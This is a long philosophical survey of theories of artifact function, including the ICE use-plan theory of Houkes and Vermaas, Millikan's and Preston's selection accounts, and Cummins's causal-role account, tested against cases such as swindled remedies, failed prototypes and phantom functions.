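Juvshik observes that some producers of New Age remedies don't believe in them and only want to swindle their customers. They neither believe nor hope that the remedies will work, so they don't meet Neander's condition. Yet a sham headache cure still seems to be for curing headaches, presumably because the producers tell customers that it is and the customers buy it for that purpose.

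Juvshik responds that artifacts can depend on human minds in more than one way. An artifact may depend only on its maker's successful intention, since Robinson Crusoe could make a hammock alone, though not a court of law. More often it also depends on a group that accepts it as the kind of thing the maker intended. Occasionally the group's acceptance is enough even though the maker failed by her own standards, as when a child thinks she has ruined the pancakes but her parents accept them as pancakes and eat them.

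The last possibility is controversial, because one could say that the child simply made bad pancakes. Juvshik is willing to drop it if necessary, and the argument against the artisan model doesn't depend on it. The cases of large teams and swindlers show that one person's intention doesn't always settle an artifact's function, but they don't refute the derivation claim, because a group's acceptance and a customer's purpose are also human attitudes.

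### Assigning a function and explaining a structure

The claim that a hammer depends on its maker's purpose can mean that the purpose *assigns the function*, so that the hammer is for driving nails because its maker meant it to be. It can also mean that the purpose *explains the structure*, so that the hammer has a hard, heavy head on a long handle because its maker wanted to drive nails and knew that such an object would do it. Both claims are true of a hammer, so they are easy to confuse.

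A purpose can give an object a function without explaining its structure. Someone who drives a screw with a coin gives the coin a temporary function, but her purpose doesn't explain why the coin is thin. Similarly, using driftwood as a bench doesn't explain its shape, because the sea shaped it before anyone thought of that use. A purpose can also explain a structure without assigning a function. W&T Avery gave its shop scale few components to make assembly easier, but easy assembly was not the scale's function.

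This distinction resembles de Ridder's, between what an artifact is for and how it works, but it is not the same. One can explain how a hammer works without mentioning anyone's purposes, but explaining why it has those parts requires saying who or what put them there.

Purposes never explain a structure completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the philosopher Steven Vogel's argument that every builder relies on processes she didn't design and doesn't fully understand. A blacksmith can harden a hammer's head by heating and quenching the steel without knowing what happens inside the metal. But she knows which result she wants and chooses the steps that lead to it.

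The derivation claim requires only that human purposes assign functions. Neander's account requires no more, since a designer can select an object whose structure she did not help shape. Thomasson's condition is stricter, because the features that make an object a member of its kind must result from the maker's attempt to put them there. Whether a trained spam filter meets her condition depends on which features those are. If the only such feature is separating spam from other mail, the developers gave the filter that feature by training it. If the features also include the procedure by which it recognizes spam, the filter may not meet the condition, because an algorithm set its internal values and the developers may not know what procedure resulted.

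## Use plans and the ICE theory of function

Neander and Baker trace an artifact's function to the person who chose or made the object. Houkes and Vermaas start from what people do with objects, which leads them to an unusual idea of what a designer is. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, mentions gardeners who discovered that beer keeps slugs from eating vegetables and told other gardeners. No brewer promoted that use, and the gardeners neither brewed nor altered the beer. Houkes still counts them as designers because they worked out how to reach a goal using an object and passed the method on.

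Engineers usually describe design differently, as turning a required function into a description of an object that can perform it. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, object that this misdescribes users. A man who wants to dry his hair can use a blow-dryer without thinking about its function. The usual description also leaves out much of what designers do. The crew of a new nuclear power station need to learn how to run it, and they can't learn that just from being told that it produces electricity and what it is made of.

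### Using and designing

A use plan is a series of considered actions for reaching a goal, and at least one of those actions involves handling an object. In an example from Houkes and Vermaas, someone who wants a fresh cup of coffee puts water into a coffee pot, fills a filter with ground coffee and takes the remaining steps. These actions form one use plan for the pot, the filter and the grounds, and using any of them means carrying out that plan.

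The goal determines which actions a plan includes and their order. Houkes points out that a driver has to engage the clutch before shifting gears, but can check the fuel and fasten the seat belt in either order. Someone who only wants to listen to the car radio in the garage has no reason to release the hand brake. Houkes judges plans by whether they are effective and efficient, and calls this a first approximation because it leaves out values such as safety and politeness.

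Houkes and Vermaas add standards of consistency, which MacIntyre (2015) summarizes in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*. A plan's goals shouldn't conflict, and the user should reasonably believe that everything the plan requires is available. Someone who knows the detergent has run out has no rational plan for doing the laundry unless it includes buying more. The plan should also rest on reasonable beliefs about the world, unlike a plan to ride a bicycle across the Atlantic.

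Vermaas and Houkes break the use of a blow-dryer into seven steps. John wants dry hair. He believes that a plan involving the dryer will achieve this, that there is electricity, and that he has the necessary skill. He dries his hair, compares the result with what he wanted, and decides whether to continue, give up or use a towel instead. People rarely think through all these steps, and Vermaas and Houkes don't suppose that they do. They call their analysis long-winded and describe it as a "rational reconstruction", which lists the beliefs and decisions that would make John's behavior rational, whether or not they crossed his mind.

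A critic can still doubt that people follow plans at all. *Use Plans* (2020), a handbook chapter, discusses the criticism that much action is a response to the situation at hand. MacIntyre reports a partial answer from Houkes and Vermaas. They don't expect a plan to specify every movement, because skill fills the gaps, and they hold that a rough plan is often better because the user can adapt it.

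If using an object is carrying out a plan, designing is primarily constructing a plan and communicating it to other people. In Vermaas and Houkes's reconstruction, a designer wants to help users reach a goal and settles on the closest feasible version of it. She then devises a plan. If the plan calls for an object that doesn't exist yet, she describes the object and how to make it, and checks that it still fits the plan. She communicates the plan and observes whether some users reach the goal. If they don't, she changes the plan, the object or her explanation. Describing a new object is an optional step, because existing objects may be enough for the plan.

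Manuals, advertisements, training courses and the shape of the object itself can all communicate a use plan. Most people have learned that buttons are for pushing and handles for holding, so a handle on a cup conveys part of its use plan. Vermaas and Houkes distinguish such cues from physical constraints. The word "push" on a door helps people who want to use the door properly, while a mechanical door closer shuts the door even when people would rather leave it open.

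### The three conditions

The ICE theory defines functions in terms of these plans. The 2010 book gives separate definitions for designers and users, which Houkes and Vermaas merged in 2011 (van Eck and Weber 2014, *Function Ascription and Explanation*). The merged definition involves an agent *a*, an item *x*, a use plan *p* for *x*, and an account *A*, which is the evidence and reasoning that *a* can draw on. Φ stands for something that *x* might be able to do because of its physical and chemical make-up.

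Agent *a* justifiably ascribes the capacity to Φ to *x* as a function, relative to *p* and *A*, if and only if:

- (I) *a* believes that *x* has the capacity to Φ, and that *p* leads to its goals partly because *x* has this capacity;
- (C) *a* can justify these beliefs on the basis of *A*; and
- (E) *a* has communicated *p* to other agents and testified to these beliefs, or else *a* has received *p* together with testimony that the designer holds them.

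The person must believe that the object can do something and that this capacity helps the plan work. She must have good grounds for both beliefs, and she must belong to a chain of communication that runs from the plan's designer to its users.

In the coffee plan, Φ for the paper filter is letting water through while holding the grounds back. An engineer at the company that makes the filter meets condition I because she believes that the paper can do this and that people who follow the plan get clear coffee partly for that reason. She could satisfy C with an account consisting of laboratory tests and some knowledge of how paper absorbs water. She meets E if she has vouched for the plan and passed it on to others, perhaps through instructions on the box.

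A customer who has never made coffee can ascribe the same function to the filter. He believes what the engineer believes about it, but his account may be only the instructions on the box or a friend's word. He can reasonably rely on these without knowing anything about paper. He meets E because he received the plan along with the company's assurance that it works. His account can also change. Houkes notes that people trust a new car because somebody designed it for transport, but a five-year-old car because they have been driving it.

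Houkes and Vermaas (2010) explain in *The ICE-function theory* that the name ICE comes from the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories they drew parts from. The borrowings are loose, since the "system" to which the object contributes is a person's plan, and the history relevant to condition E goes back only to the person who designed that plan, not through generations of copies.

The ICE conditions exclude most of what an artifact does. A coffee filter can burn, for example, but that capacity doesn't help anyone make coffee. The conditions also exclude most of what designers want. Vermaas and Houkes imagine an engineer who designs a laser-guided saw partly to prove her skill and partly to help her company win market share. Proving her skill isn't a function of the saw under the ICE theory, because it is neither a goal of the plan she gives to users nor a physical capacity of the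 saw. It would be a function if functions were simply the designer's purposes. Spreading sawdust is a physical capacity of the saw, but it isn't a function either, because it doesn't contribute to the plan's success.

This improves on simpler intention theories, which make it hard to tell which of a designer's many intentions matter. It may also help with Juvshik's problem of products made by large teams. Engineers who disagree about what they are making may still release a product with a single set of instructions.

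### One tablet, two plans

On this theory, functions are always relative to a plan. For example, taking aspirin to relieve pain and taking it to prevent blood clots are different plans because they have different goals. A tablet has the function of relieving pain relative to the first plan and of preventing clots relative to the second. Houkes and Vermaas conclude that the same tablet is a painkiller when someone takes it for pain and a blood thinner when she takes it to prevent clots.

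On the ICE theory, the older plan for using aspirin has no priority over the newer one, which other people designed, had good grounds for and communicated to doctors and patients. A theory that ties function to the original maker's intention has to treat the newer use as a departure from what aspirin is for. The ICE theory's reasoning also covers Koslicki's example of Bell's telephone, since later engineers designed the plan that gives modern telephones their main function.

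### Ascribing a function and having one

The definition states when a person is *justified in ascribing* a function to an object, not when the object has one, so it is an epistemic theory in Kroes's terms. Vaccari's criticism assumes this reading. Houkes and Vermaas also describe their approach as normative. They want to evaluate how people use and talk about artifacts, and don't claim to describe what people actually do.

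As a result, two people can differ about an object's function without either of them making a mistake in reasoning. Artiga discusses Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy made by diluting duck liver and heart to one part in 10<sup>400</sup>. A chemist who knows this can't justify the belief that it treats disease, so she isn't justified in ascribing that function to it. A customer who has only the word of a trusted pharmacist might be justified in doing so. Artiga, however, thinks that the remedy simply has the function of treating disease, and that scientists who call it ineffective assume that it does.

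Another of Juvshik's examples, swindlers who sell New Age remedies, has an odder result. A swindler doesn't believe in the remedy, so he fails condition I. His customer receives a plan and false testimony that its designer believes in it. If she has no reason for suspicion, she can justifiably ascribe a function to the remedy that the seller cannot. That seems right about what each is entitled to believe, but it doesn't settle what the remedy is for.

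The ICE theory therefore supports the derivation claim only indirectly. The ICE conditions specify who may ascribe a function to an artifact, whereas the derivation claim concerns what settles that function. To link the two, one must add either that having a function consists only in someone's being entitled to ascribe it, or that the object must also actually have the capacity, as Vermaas required in his 2009 wording. De Ridder adds such a premise when he writes that artifacts have no functions by themselves and acquire them from plans, users, designers and their justified beliefs. Houkes and Vermaas also class their theory as intentionalist.

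### How the theory meets the four tests

Vermaas and Houkes's first test was that a theory should distinguish proper functions from accidental ones. They do this by distinguishing between kinds of use plan. On their account, proper use follows a plan that a society has made standard, usually because recognized designers constructed and communicated it, and a proper function is a function relative to such a plan. The woman who pounds in a nail with her shoe also has a plan, perhaps a good one, but it is not the standard plan for shoes. The climbers' new use of the figure-eight also began as a non-standard plan, but it gained standing as it spread and manufacturers endorsed it.

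Proper use is distinct from rational use. Vermaas and Houkes mention a parent who soothes a baby with the monotonous noise of a blow-dryer. This is improper but rational, and one of the authors reports that it works. Drying one's hair in the shower is neither proper nor rational. A user who follows the manual exactly uses the device properly, but can only hope that its designers made a good plan.

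MacIntyre finds the standard for proper use arbitrary. In Houkes and Vermaas's example, prisoners escape by turning their bedsheets into a rope, a use that is rational but improper. MacIntyre points out that by the same reasoning it would be improper to escape with a ladder or a key, and he asks whether every use that lacks social approval is improper, or only those that a society forbids. Preston goes further, arguing that intentionalist theories, including theirs, fail this test altogether. The plan-based answer explains why the shoe isn't a hammer, but only by relying on a social fact about whose plans people privilege, which the three conditions don't mention.

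The second test was that an artifact should keep its proper function when it breaks. Since a justified belief can be false, the theory easily accounts for undetected faults. De Ridder imagines that a practical joker has secretly removed the microphone from his phone. He still has every reason to believe that he can call his mother on it, so he is justified in ascribing that function. Once he discovers the joke, he no longer believes that the phone can transmit his voice, and condition I fails. To fix this, de Ridder lets condition I include the belief that the object *should* have the capacity, for example because it would have had it if nobody had interfered.

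Condition C meets the third test, that something beyond people's wishes must support a function. It therefore separates the plague masks from the matchstick spacecraft, which Baker's and Thomasson's success conditions couldn't do. However, the distinction depends on what the people knew rather than on what the objects could do.

Broken objects make the third test harder to meet. Artiga describes a phone with a motherboard so damaged that he doesn't expect the phone ever to work again. The phone seems to have a function that it can't perform, but it is hard to say what supports that function now. Artiga reports that Houkes and Vermaas answer that the support depends on whether someone could repair the object. He replies that an artifact could then gain or lose a function merely because somebody invented a new repair technique. He also suspects that the idea of repair already assumes a function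 to restore.

The fourth test is whether the theory assigns correct functions to new inventions. The first nuclear power station had no predecessors, but its engineers had chosen its design for its capacity to generate electricity, had good reasons to expect success and had told others how to run it. According to a passage from the 2010 book, quoted by van Eck and Weber, the history that the theory requires may lie entirely within the design process, so even a wholly new artifact can have a function.

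The theory handles a solitary inventor less well. If she has shown her prototype to nobody, she hasn't met condition E. Houkes allows that a designer might communicate a plan only to herself, by memorizing it, but he calls this a borderline case. The can opener that only dents cans is also a problem. Before the first trial, the inventor may have had good grounds for expecting it to work. Afterward she no longer believes that it can open cans, and she can't blame a practical joker. If she insists that it *should* open cans, her only reason seems to be the one Neander's theory gives, that she meant it to.

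### Users who ignore the plan

A theory built on plans and communication invites the objection that users often pay no attention to designers. Houkes considers four versions of it.

Users often invent uses of their own. Houkes's examples include using beer in the garden and the terrorists' use of airliners as flying bombs on September 11, 2001. He argues that "designer" names a role, not a profession. An engineer is a user when she brushes her teeth, and a gardener is a designer when she works out a new use for beer and tells her neighbors. Professional designers usually have more expertise, and society gives their plans a privileged status, but this doesn't make their plans rational or other people's irrational.

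Designers also change their minds. Spencer Silver set out to develop a strong glue and produced a very weak one, which another designer later found ideal for removable notes. If Silver's original intention fixed the function, the adhesive on those notes would be a failed strong glue. Houkes replies that only communicated plans count. The material failed by the standard of the plan for a glue but succeeded by the standard of the plan for removable notes.

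Most people don't read manuals, and beds and teapots usually don't come with them. Houkes answers that designers can reach users in other ways, such as advertisements, and that the plan matters even when nobody studies it. He describes a driver who replaces her old car with a new one that is identical except for a catalytic converter. She fills it with leaded fuel, as she always has, and the fuel clogs the converter. If she complains, the dealer can point out that she should have switched to unleaded. But if nobody told her about the change, she isn't to blame. In either case, who is at fault depends on what the designers communicated. His answer is a good defense of the claim that communication affects responsibility, but a weaker account of how people learn to use things, because, as Preston objects, they mostly learn from other users.

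Finally, nobody knows who designed the first raft or the first hairpin, and knowing wouldn't help anyone use one. Houkes offers two replies to this problem. First, generations of successful use provide evidence at least as strong as the original designer's word, so her testimony no longer matters. Her plan still governs the use indirectly, as long as people are carrying out the same plan. Second, old kinds of artifact come in newer types. The inventor of the toothbrush is unknown, but a company makes and is responsible for each type sold today. The differences between types can matter, since people assume that a hard adult brush damages a baby's enamel.

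### Parts, wholes and engineers

Engineers tend to think that an artifact has its function because of its physical structure, and they seldom mention plans or goals in their descriptions. In *The physical connection*, Vermaas (2006) asked how far the ICE theory could agree with this view. He found that engineers can ascribe a function to a component on the basis of physical and chemical structure alone, but that they have to consider what users want and do to ascribe one to the whole artifact.

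Engineers can describe a component's function without mentioning its use plan because the component's user is another engineer. The use plan for a kettle's heating element, for example, is to combine it with a body, a lid and a switch in a certain arrangement to make an object that can boil water. The goal of this plan is itself a physical capacity, so an engineer can write only that the element gives off heat and that the kettle can boil water partly because of it. The kettle's own function can't be described this way, because its physical capacities also include muffling a ringing phone and propping open a door, and only people's goals and actions single out boiling water. Vermaas (2009), in *The Flexible Meaning of Function in Engineering*, calls leaving out such information "cloaking". He argues that a full description connects structure, behavior, function, action and goal, and that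 engineers often leave out action and goal.

Vermaas also asked what would remain of the ICE theory if engineers adopted it and kept only what they needed. He calls the result the Fiat account. It holds that an artifact has the capacity to Φ as a function if and only if engineers decide that it is to have this capacity as a technologically useful one, and record the decision in documents such as patents, design files and handbooks. The documentation requirement rules out crank proposals such as perpetual motion machines, which wouldn't meet the standards for engineering documents.

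The Fiat account does fairly well on the four tests. Capacities that stay in patents and handbooks for a long time count as proper functions, and those that appear only occasionally in design documents count as accidental. A broken device keeps its documented function, and engineers' expertise supports ascribing that function to it. The account has more difficulty with innovation by users, because uses such as driving a crying baby to sleep or opening a tin with a coin are unlikely to reach a handbook. Vermaas mainly objects that the account no longer explains how an artifact's function relates to the goals for which people use it. He considers the account a philosophical step backward, even if engineers might prefer it.

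The Fiat account is also a much blunter version of the derivation claim. The ICE theory concerns which functions people may justifiably ascribe to artifacts, while on the Fiat account a profession's decisions give artifacts their functions.

In their 2003 paper, Vermaas and Houkes suspected that their analysis was less suitable for software design and civil engineering, because designers in those fields might concentrate on describing something that performs certain functions and work much less on plans for its use. A spam filter fits this description. Its user does little except read her mail, so the use plan is very short, and most of the designers' effort goes into what the filter does without her.

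### Plans before functions

Many philosophers have thought that an artifact's function is its essence, so that to be a screwdriver is to be for driving screws. *Actions versus functions* (2004) opens with the complaint that philosophers of artifacts look at little else. Houkes and Vermaas argue that either functions aren't the key concept for describing how people use and design things, or they are, but only once explained in terms of use plans. Either way, function isn't the most basic fact about an artifact. They admit that the argument would fail if somebody produced a theory that passed the four tests without appealing to plans or anything similar.

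Van Eck and Weber provide some support of a different kind. They ask why companies came to produce the computer mouse. A good answer would describe its designer Douglas Engelbart's plan for using it, the goal of giving a computer commands without touching the keyboard, his evidence, and the people he told. This answer doesn't contain the word "function", and it is better than saying that Engelbart justifiably ascribed to the mouse the function of indicating positions on a screen. Van Eck and Weber still find functions valuable for explaining why a device has failed and how it works, and for comparing components.

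If plans are more basic than functions, one might define artifacts by their plans, as Houkes and Vermaas try to do. On their first definition, an object is an artifact if someone has designed and communicated a use plan that involves handling it, and people justifiably ascribe a function to it within that plan. The plan also determines what kind of artifact it is. The same piece of steel and plastic is a screwdriver while its owner builds a shed and a bottle opener while he opens a soda. An airplane becomes a museum piece once it is retired and put on exhibit.

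Houkes and Vermaas accept much of this relativity, but it has limits and raises problems. Because society privileges some plans, one can still say that a screwdriver isn't really a paint-can opener. In other cases no single plan is privileged. The Rhine is properly a source of cooling water in some places and a place to swim in others, and regulations support both uses. Two stretches of it could then be the same cooling agent but not the same recreational artifact, and most philosophers doubt that identity can be relative in this way. It is also unclear how finely to distinguish plans. If one person jiggles a tea bag in a cup to make tea quickly and another leaves one in a pot to steep, Houkes and Vermaas see no clear answer to whether the tea bags are different artifacts. They reply that mental states and events are vague too, and that few people want to give those up.

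They take another consequence more seriously, which is that almost anything would become an artifact on this definition as soon as someone had a plan for using it, and would stop being one when people forgot the plan. Running water is an artifact because people use it to cool nuclear power stations and to wash their hair. Jupiter is one because engineers use its gravity to accelerate space probes. Even taxi drivers might qualify, since people use them to get from the airport to a hotel.

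They solve this by adding a condition about production. An object is an artifact, and more specifically a thing for Φ-ing, if and only if someone intentionally produced it for some purpose Ψ and it belongs to a use plan relative to which people justifiably ascribe the capacity to Φ to it as a function. The first part excludes rivers and planets, while the second determines what kind of artifact the object is. Φ and Ψ can differ, so a tablet produced as a painkiller can still be a blood thinner if a later plan uses it that way.

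The new condition requires an account of what it is to produce something, and Houkes and Vermaas concede that they don't have one. If production has to start from raw materials, a raft assembled from driftwood isn't an artifact. If any physical change for a practical purpose is enough, Jupiter is an artifact again, because using it to accelerate a probe alters its orbit very slightly. One also has to decide which of a producer's intentions are relevant. A company may make cell phones to increase its market share, but that doesn't put them in the same category as cars made for the same reason.

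## Functions fixed by selection, copying and causal role

Houkes and Vermaas struggled to decide which of a producer's intentions make an object the kind of thing it is. Selection theories make this question less pressing, because they base an object's function on what earlier objects of the same kind did. On such a theory, a hammer is for driving nails because earlier hammers drove nails and people kept making hammers for that reason. On a causal-role theory, a part's function is what it now contributes to a larger system, regardless of its history or anyone's intentions. Philosophers developed both approaches largely to explain the functions of hearts and other organs, which have no designer.

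### Millikan's direct and derived functions

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends a selection theory that she had published five years earlier. She means her definition to be theoretical, like a chemist's definition of water, rather than to capture what people ordinarily mean by "function". Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, quotes a rough version of it. An item has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier items (or a copy of a copy), the copied features helped those earlier items do F, and the item exists because those earlier items did F.

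Millikan calls this a *direct* proper function. A claw hammer has the direct proper function of driving nails, since toolmakers copied its hard head from hammers that drove nails well. A broken hammer keeps this function because damage doesn't change what it was copied from. A hammer's ringing noise isn't a function, because nobody made more hammers for the noise. The theory also easily explains why today's telephones are for conversation, whatever Bell had in mind, since they descend from models that people bought and copied for that use.

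New items are harder to account for because they have no ancestors. Millikan's favorite example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has turned before. The shade has no history of helping chameleons hide, but the color-changing mechanism does, and its direct proper function is to match the animal to its surroundings. The new brown's function of camouflaging the chameleon is a *derived* proper function, which it gets from this mechanism.

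Millikan thinks human intentions work like the chameleon's mechanism. They evolved because they helped people bring about what they intended. If someone sets out to make a can opener, her intention gives the resulting device the derived proper function of opening cans, even if the device works in an entirely new way or only dents the cans.

So intention has a larger role in Millikan's theory than the label "selection theory" suggests. Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, quotes her remark that "tools simply as such have only derived proper functions". A traditional hammer has a direct function too, but every tool has whatever function its designer meant it to have. For new devices, then, Millikan agrees with Neander that the designer's intention settles the function, but unlike Neander she appeals to natural selection to explain why it can.

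### Copying without the maker's say

Crawford Elder gives makers less influence. His *copied kinds* include organs and artifacts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes each kind as a cluster of properties: a distinctive shape or make-up, a function that explains why some mechanism copies that shape, and a usual place among other things. Kittens have whiskers because whiskers in the right position on the face helped earlier cats feel their way in the dark. Floor lamps spread from one household to the next because they helped people see when placed in the right position among the furniture. Elder writes that the history behind an artisan's work "shapes his shaping", and he considers this history largely or entirely independent of the artisan's will.

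Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics*, observe that Elder describes the copying of household screwdrivers without mentioning designing, manufacturing or using. His point is persuasive for a single artisan, since an apprentice lamp maker can't change what lamps are for by thinking that they are for something else. But people would stop making lamps if nobody wanted light, whereas cats would go on growing whiskers whatever they wanted. Elder's theory also leaves out some ordinary things, such as neckties, which he concedes aren't a copied kind because they don't seem to have a proper function.

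Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, uses accidental inventions to argue for a selection theory of function. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to make a malaria treatment. Frank Epperson made the first popsicle by leaving a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night. In each case someone noticed that the result did something desirable, and people then reproduced it for that effect. Eaton thinks that planned inventions also get their functions through copying.

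These accidents are a problem for anyone who thinks the purpose must come before the object. They are less of a problem for the derivation claim, because the person who notices that frozen fruit drink is nice to eat, and makes more, already has a purpose for it. Eaton also objects that transferring a maker's goals into an object would take something like magic. But an intention theorist doesn't need any transfer, because a function can be a relation between an object and its maker, just as on Eaton's theory it is a relation between an object and its ancestors.

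### What a part does for the whole

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) rejects the assumption, shared by most selection theorists, that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. He thinks this is true only of artifacts. We can explain why a sundial has an upright rod by saying that the rod casts a shadow that shows the time, because that was somebody's reason for putting it there. But suppose a building collapsed, leaving a piece of stone stuck upright in a mosaic, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Cummins allows that standard use may give the stone a function, but the function doesn't explain how the stone got there.

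Cummins argues that in science, functions explain how a larger system can do something. An assembly line can build a car because each worker or machine does one task and the tasks are done in a certain order. A worker also talks, sneezes and walks to lunch, but his function on the line is the task that helps explain how the line builds cars.

Cummins turns this into a definition. Let *s* be a system, *x* one of its parts, and *A* an analysis of how *s* is able to do something, Ψ. Then *x* has the function of Φ-ing in *s*, relative to *A*, if and only if:

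- *x* is capable of Φ-ing in *s*; and
- *A* adequately explains the capacity of *s* to Ψ, partly by appealing to the capacity of *x* to Φ.

In a pump with a one-way valve, the pump is *s*, moving water is Ψ, the valve is *x* and stopping the water from flowing back is Φ. The definition doesn't mention anyone's purposes. Cummins explains in a footnote that he set aside the intentions of designers and users because many things scientists analyze, such as brains, have no designer. He adds that the real and intended functions of social institutions and complex computers are likely to differ.

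Cummins's definition is very permissive. Griffiths imagines a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe so that it lets water through in only one direction. The dirt functions as a valve relative to an explanation of how the pipe controls the flow. Similarly, the liver has the function of housing parasites relative to an explanation of how people die of liver flukes. Griffiths accepts these as functions in Cummins's sense, but not as proper functions, because nobody would say that the dirt is there *for* controlling the flow.

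Malfunction is a more serious difficulty. A valve that has rusted open can't stop water, so by the first condition stopping water is no longer its function and it can't be failing at it. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, describe a recent solution by Brandon Conley, who treats malfunction as failing to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. This works when one valve has rusted and the others are good. But if every pump of a given model has useless valves, we have to decide whether valves in other models are similar enough to set the standard, and Cummins's definition gives no guidance on that.

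### Preston's two functions

Preston thinks that artifacts have both proper functions and system functions. Plates have the proper function of holding food, which they get from a history of copying, as in Millikan's account of direct functions. Preston takes the idea of system functions from Cummins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her examples of a plate used as a saucer under a potted plant and a stack of plates used to press water out of tofu. Her account clearly meets the test about proper and accidental functions, because manufacturers make plates because earlier plates held food, not because some were used as saucers for plants.

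Artiga objects that on this view a hammer has two functions with the same content, since driving nails is both its proper function and its system function. But distinguishing the two helps describe a hammer with a snapped handle, which has lost its system function but kept its proper function.

Preston leaves out Millikan's derived functions. According to Bamford, she thinks they arbitrarily favor designers over users, since users' intentions presumably also evolved to achieve their goals. Millikan could reply that the chameleon's mechanism gives a function only to the color it produces. The woman who pounds in a nail with her shoe didn't produce the heel, so her intention gives it no derived function. If she had filed the heel flat to make it a better hammer, we would naturally say that the flat part was for hammering. This reply preserves the distinction between designers and users in many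 cases, but it denies derived functions to things that people use without changing them, such as the beer that gardeners put out for slugs.

Preston leaves the designer's intention out of her account of function, but she still has to explain how people make plates on purpose. She answers that the same process produces both plates and people's purposes. A child who grows up among plates learns to want them, and later buys or makes them. Even inventive uses depend on what is already around, since nobody can intend to put a plate under a potted plant in a society that lacks plates or potted plants. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she concludes that there is no longer any point in asking whether the purpose or the function came first, because one social process keeps producing both.

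This is a good argument against the idea that designers create functions from nothing. It is a weaker argument against the derivation claim, which is about what settles a function, not where purposes come from. A person may have learned to want plates from her parents, and her parents from theirs, but plates could still be for holding food because people want them for that. To refute the claim, Preston would need a case in which an artifact's history of copying would give it a different function from the one people's purposes would give it.

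### The marigold beer exchange

Vermaas and Houkes applied their four tests to selection theories in 2003. They distinguished theories that rely on copying but not intention from theories that rely on intention but not copying. They argued that the copying theories fail the innovation test because the first zipper was not a copy of anything. In their view, only a theory based on intention could pass all four tests, and they offered an early form of the ICE theory.

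In *Of marigold beer*, Preston replied that intention-based theories, including theirs, fail the test of distinguishing proper from accidental functions. Her main argument, which Bamford quotes, is that if a designer's purpose gives an artifact a proper function, a user's purpose should too. Opening tins would then be as much a proper function of the screwdriver as driving screws. Since she had to give up one test, she gave up the one about innovation, so on her view a new artifact has no proper function until people start to reproduce it. She explained that individual designers have neither the knowledge nor the control to determine how a society will copy and use their work.

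In her 2013 book, as Bamford describes it, Preston tries to make this easier to accept. A working prototype can opener has the system function of opening cans because it plays a part in how a society preserves food, while one that doesn't work has no system function. She adds that inventors mostly make small changes to existing kinds of thing, so most prototypes count as copies and inherit a proper function.

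Longy had tried to defend selection theories in another way. In Longy's example, engineers test several designs for an airbag trigger in a crash laboratory, and the winner gets its function by being selected over its rivals for what it actually did. Bamford answers that nobody would test a device as an airbag trigger unless it was already meant to be one. The engineers might also reject the design that performed best because another was cheaper to install.

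Bamford thinks Preston's view misdescribes design as well. Australia's building code sets the minimum width of the exits from a spectator stand according to how many people the stand holds. The code includes values for stands that nobody has built, and it lets architects show by calculation or testing that a new kind of exit is adequate. If exits had no function until they had a history of use, regulators would have to wait for fires before they could set these requirements. Exits are alike because they have to meet the same requirement, and Bamford concludes that the function explains the standard shape, whereas Preston had claimed the reverse.

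Each side is right about the test it put forward. Vermaas and Houkes can answer Preston only by appealing to the plans that a society has made standard, so they need more than the designer's intentions. Preston's view, however, can't explain why the inventor of the can opener that only dents cans is disappointed, because on that view the device has no function to fail at. It has no proper function, because it has no ancestors, and no system function, because it doesn't work. Things that nobody copies are a further problem. The Sydney Opera House hasn't been copied, but it would still be a bad opera house if the audience couldn't hear the singers.

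Preston's theory fails the innovation test as Vermaas and Houkes worded it in 2003. Under their later, looser wording, it fails only for prototypes that don't work.

There may also be a way to pass both tests. Preston's dilemma assumes that designers and users stand in the same position toward an object, so the theorist must find some reason to privilege the designer. Bamford argues that they differ in their obligations. Designers work to a brief, which lists what the thing has to do and under what conditions, and expresses what users will want. The screwdriver's designer owes its buyers something that turns screws, whereas the person who levers open a tin with it owes nobody anything. This explains why only one of these purposes sets a standard, without appealing to a history of copying. The account works better for products that somebody has promised to somebody else than for those of a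 solitary inventor, whose brief exists only in her own mind.

### Copied for an effect they never had

Preston's phantom functions pose a different problem for selection theories than new devices, which haven't been copied yet. People have copied amulets for centuries, but never because an amulet succeeded in warding off evil. Other examples are feng shui mirrors, which people hang to deflect a kind of energy called *qi*, and the lotions that men once rubbed on their heads to cure baldness. Bamford adds the penitentiary, which spread throughout the nineteenth century even though it didn't make its inmates penitent.

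Intention theories most easily explain how a lotion that doesn't grow hair can have the function of growing it, since somebody meant it to. On the ICE theory, whether it has that function depends on whether that person had good grounds for believing it would work. Millikan's direct functions don't cover the lotion, because no earlier lotion grew hair, but her derived functions do, because the maker intended it to grow hair. On Cummins's theory the lotion lacks the function, but he remarks that in some contexts people would properly describe a device as being for preventing accidents even though it can't prevent them.

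A selection theorist who does not appeal to derived functions can deny that there are any phantom functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as much less plausible than denying functions to failed prototypes, because amulets, religious objects and useless medicines are so common. The theorist could instead look for an effect that these things do have and call that their function. Bug zappers do kill insects, so one could say that their function is to kill insects, not to reduce the number of mosquitoes. A useless headache remedy may comfort the people who take it, but they think they are paying for headache relief, and comfort alone would not satisfy them.

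Preston at first accepted that her theory excluded phantom functions. In 2013 she revised her definition of proper function so that earlier items of a type needn't have performed the function. As Bamford quotes the revised definition, an artifact has the proper function of producing an effect if producing it, "whether it actually does so or not", helps explain how people used earlier items of the type, and if that use contributed to the items' reproduction.

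Bamford's objection seems decisive, because an effect that never happened can't explain anything. The lotions neither grew hair nor made men taller, yet only growing hair was their function. People bought and sold the lotions for growing hair, not for adding height. The beliefs and purposes of buyers and sellers explain this difference, so Preston's revised definition needs the intentions she had tried to do without.

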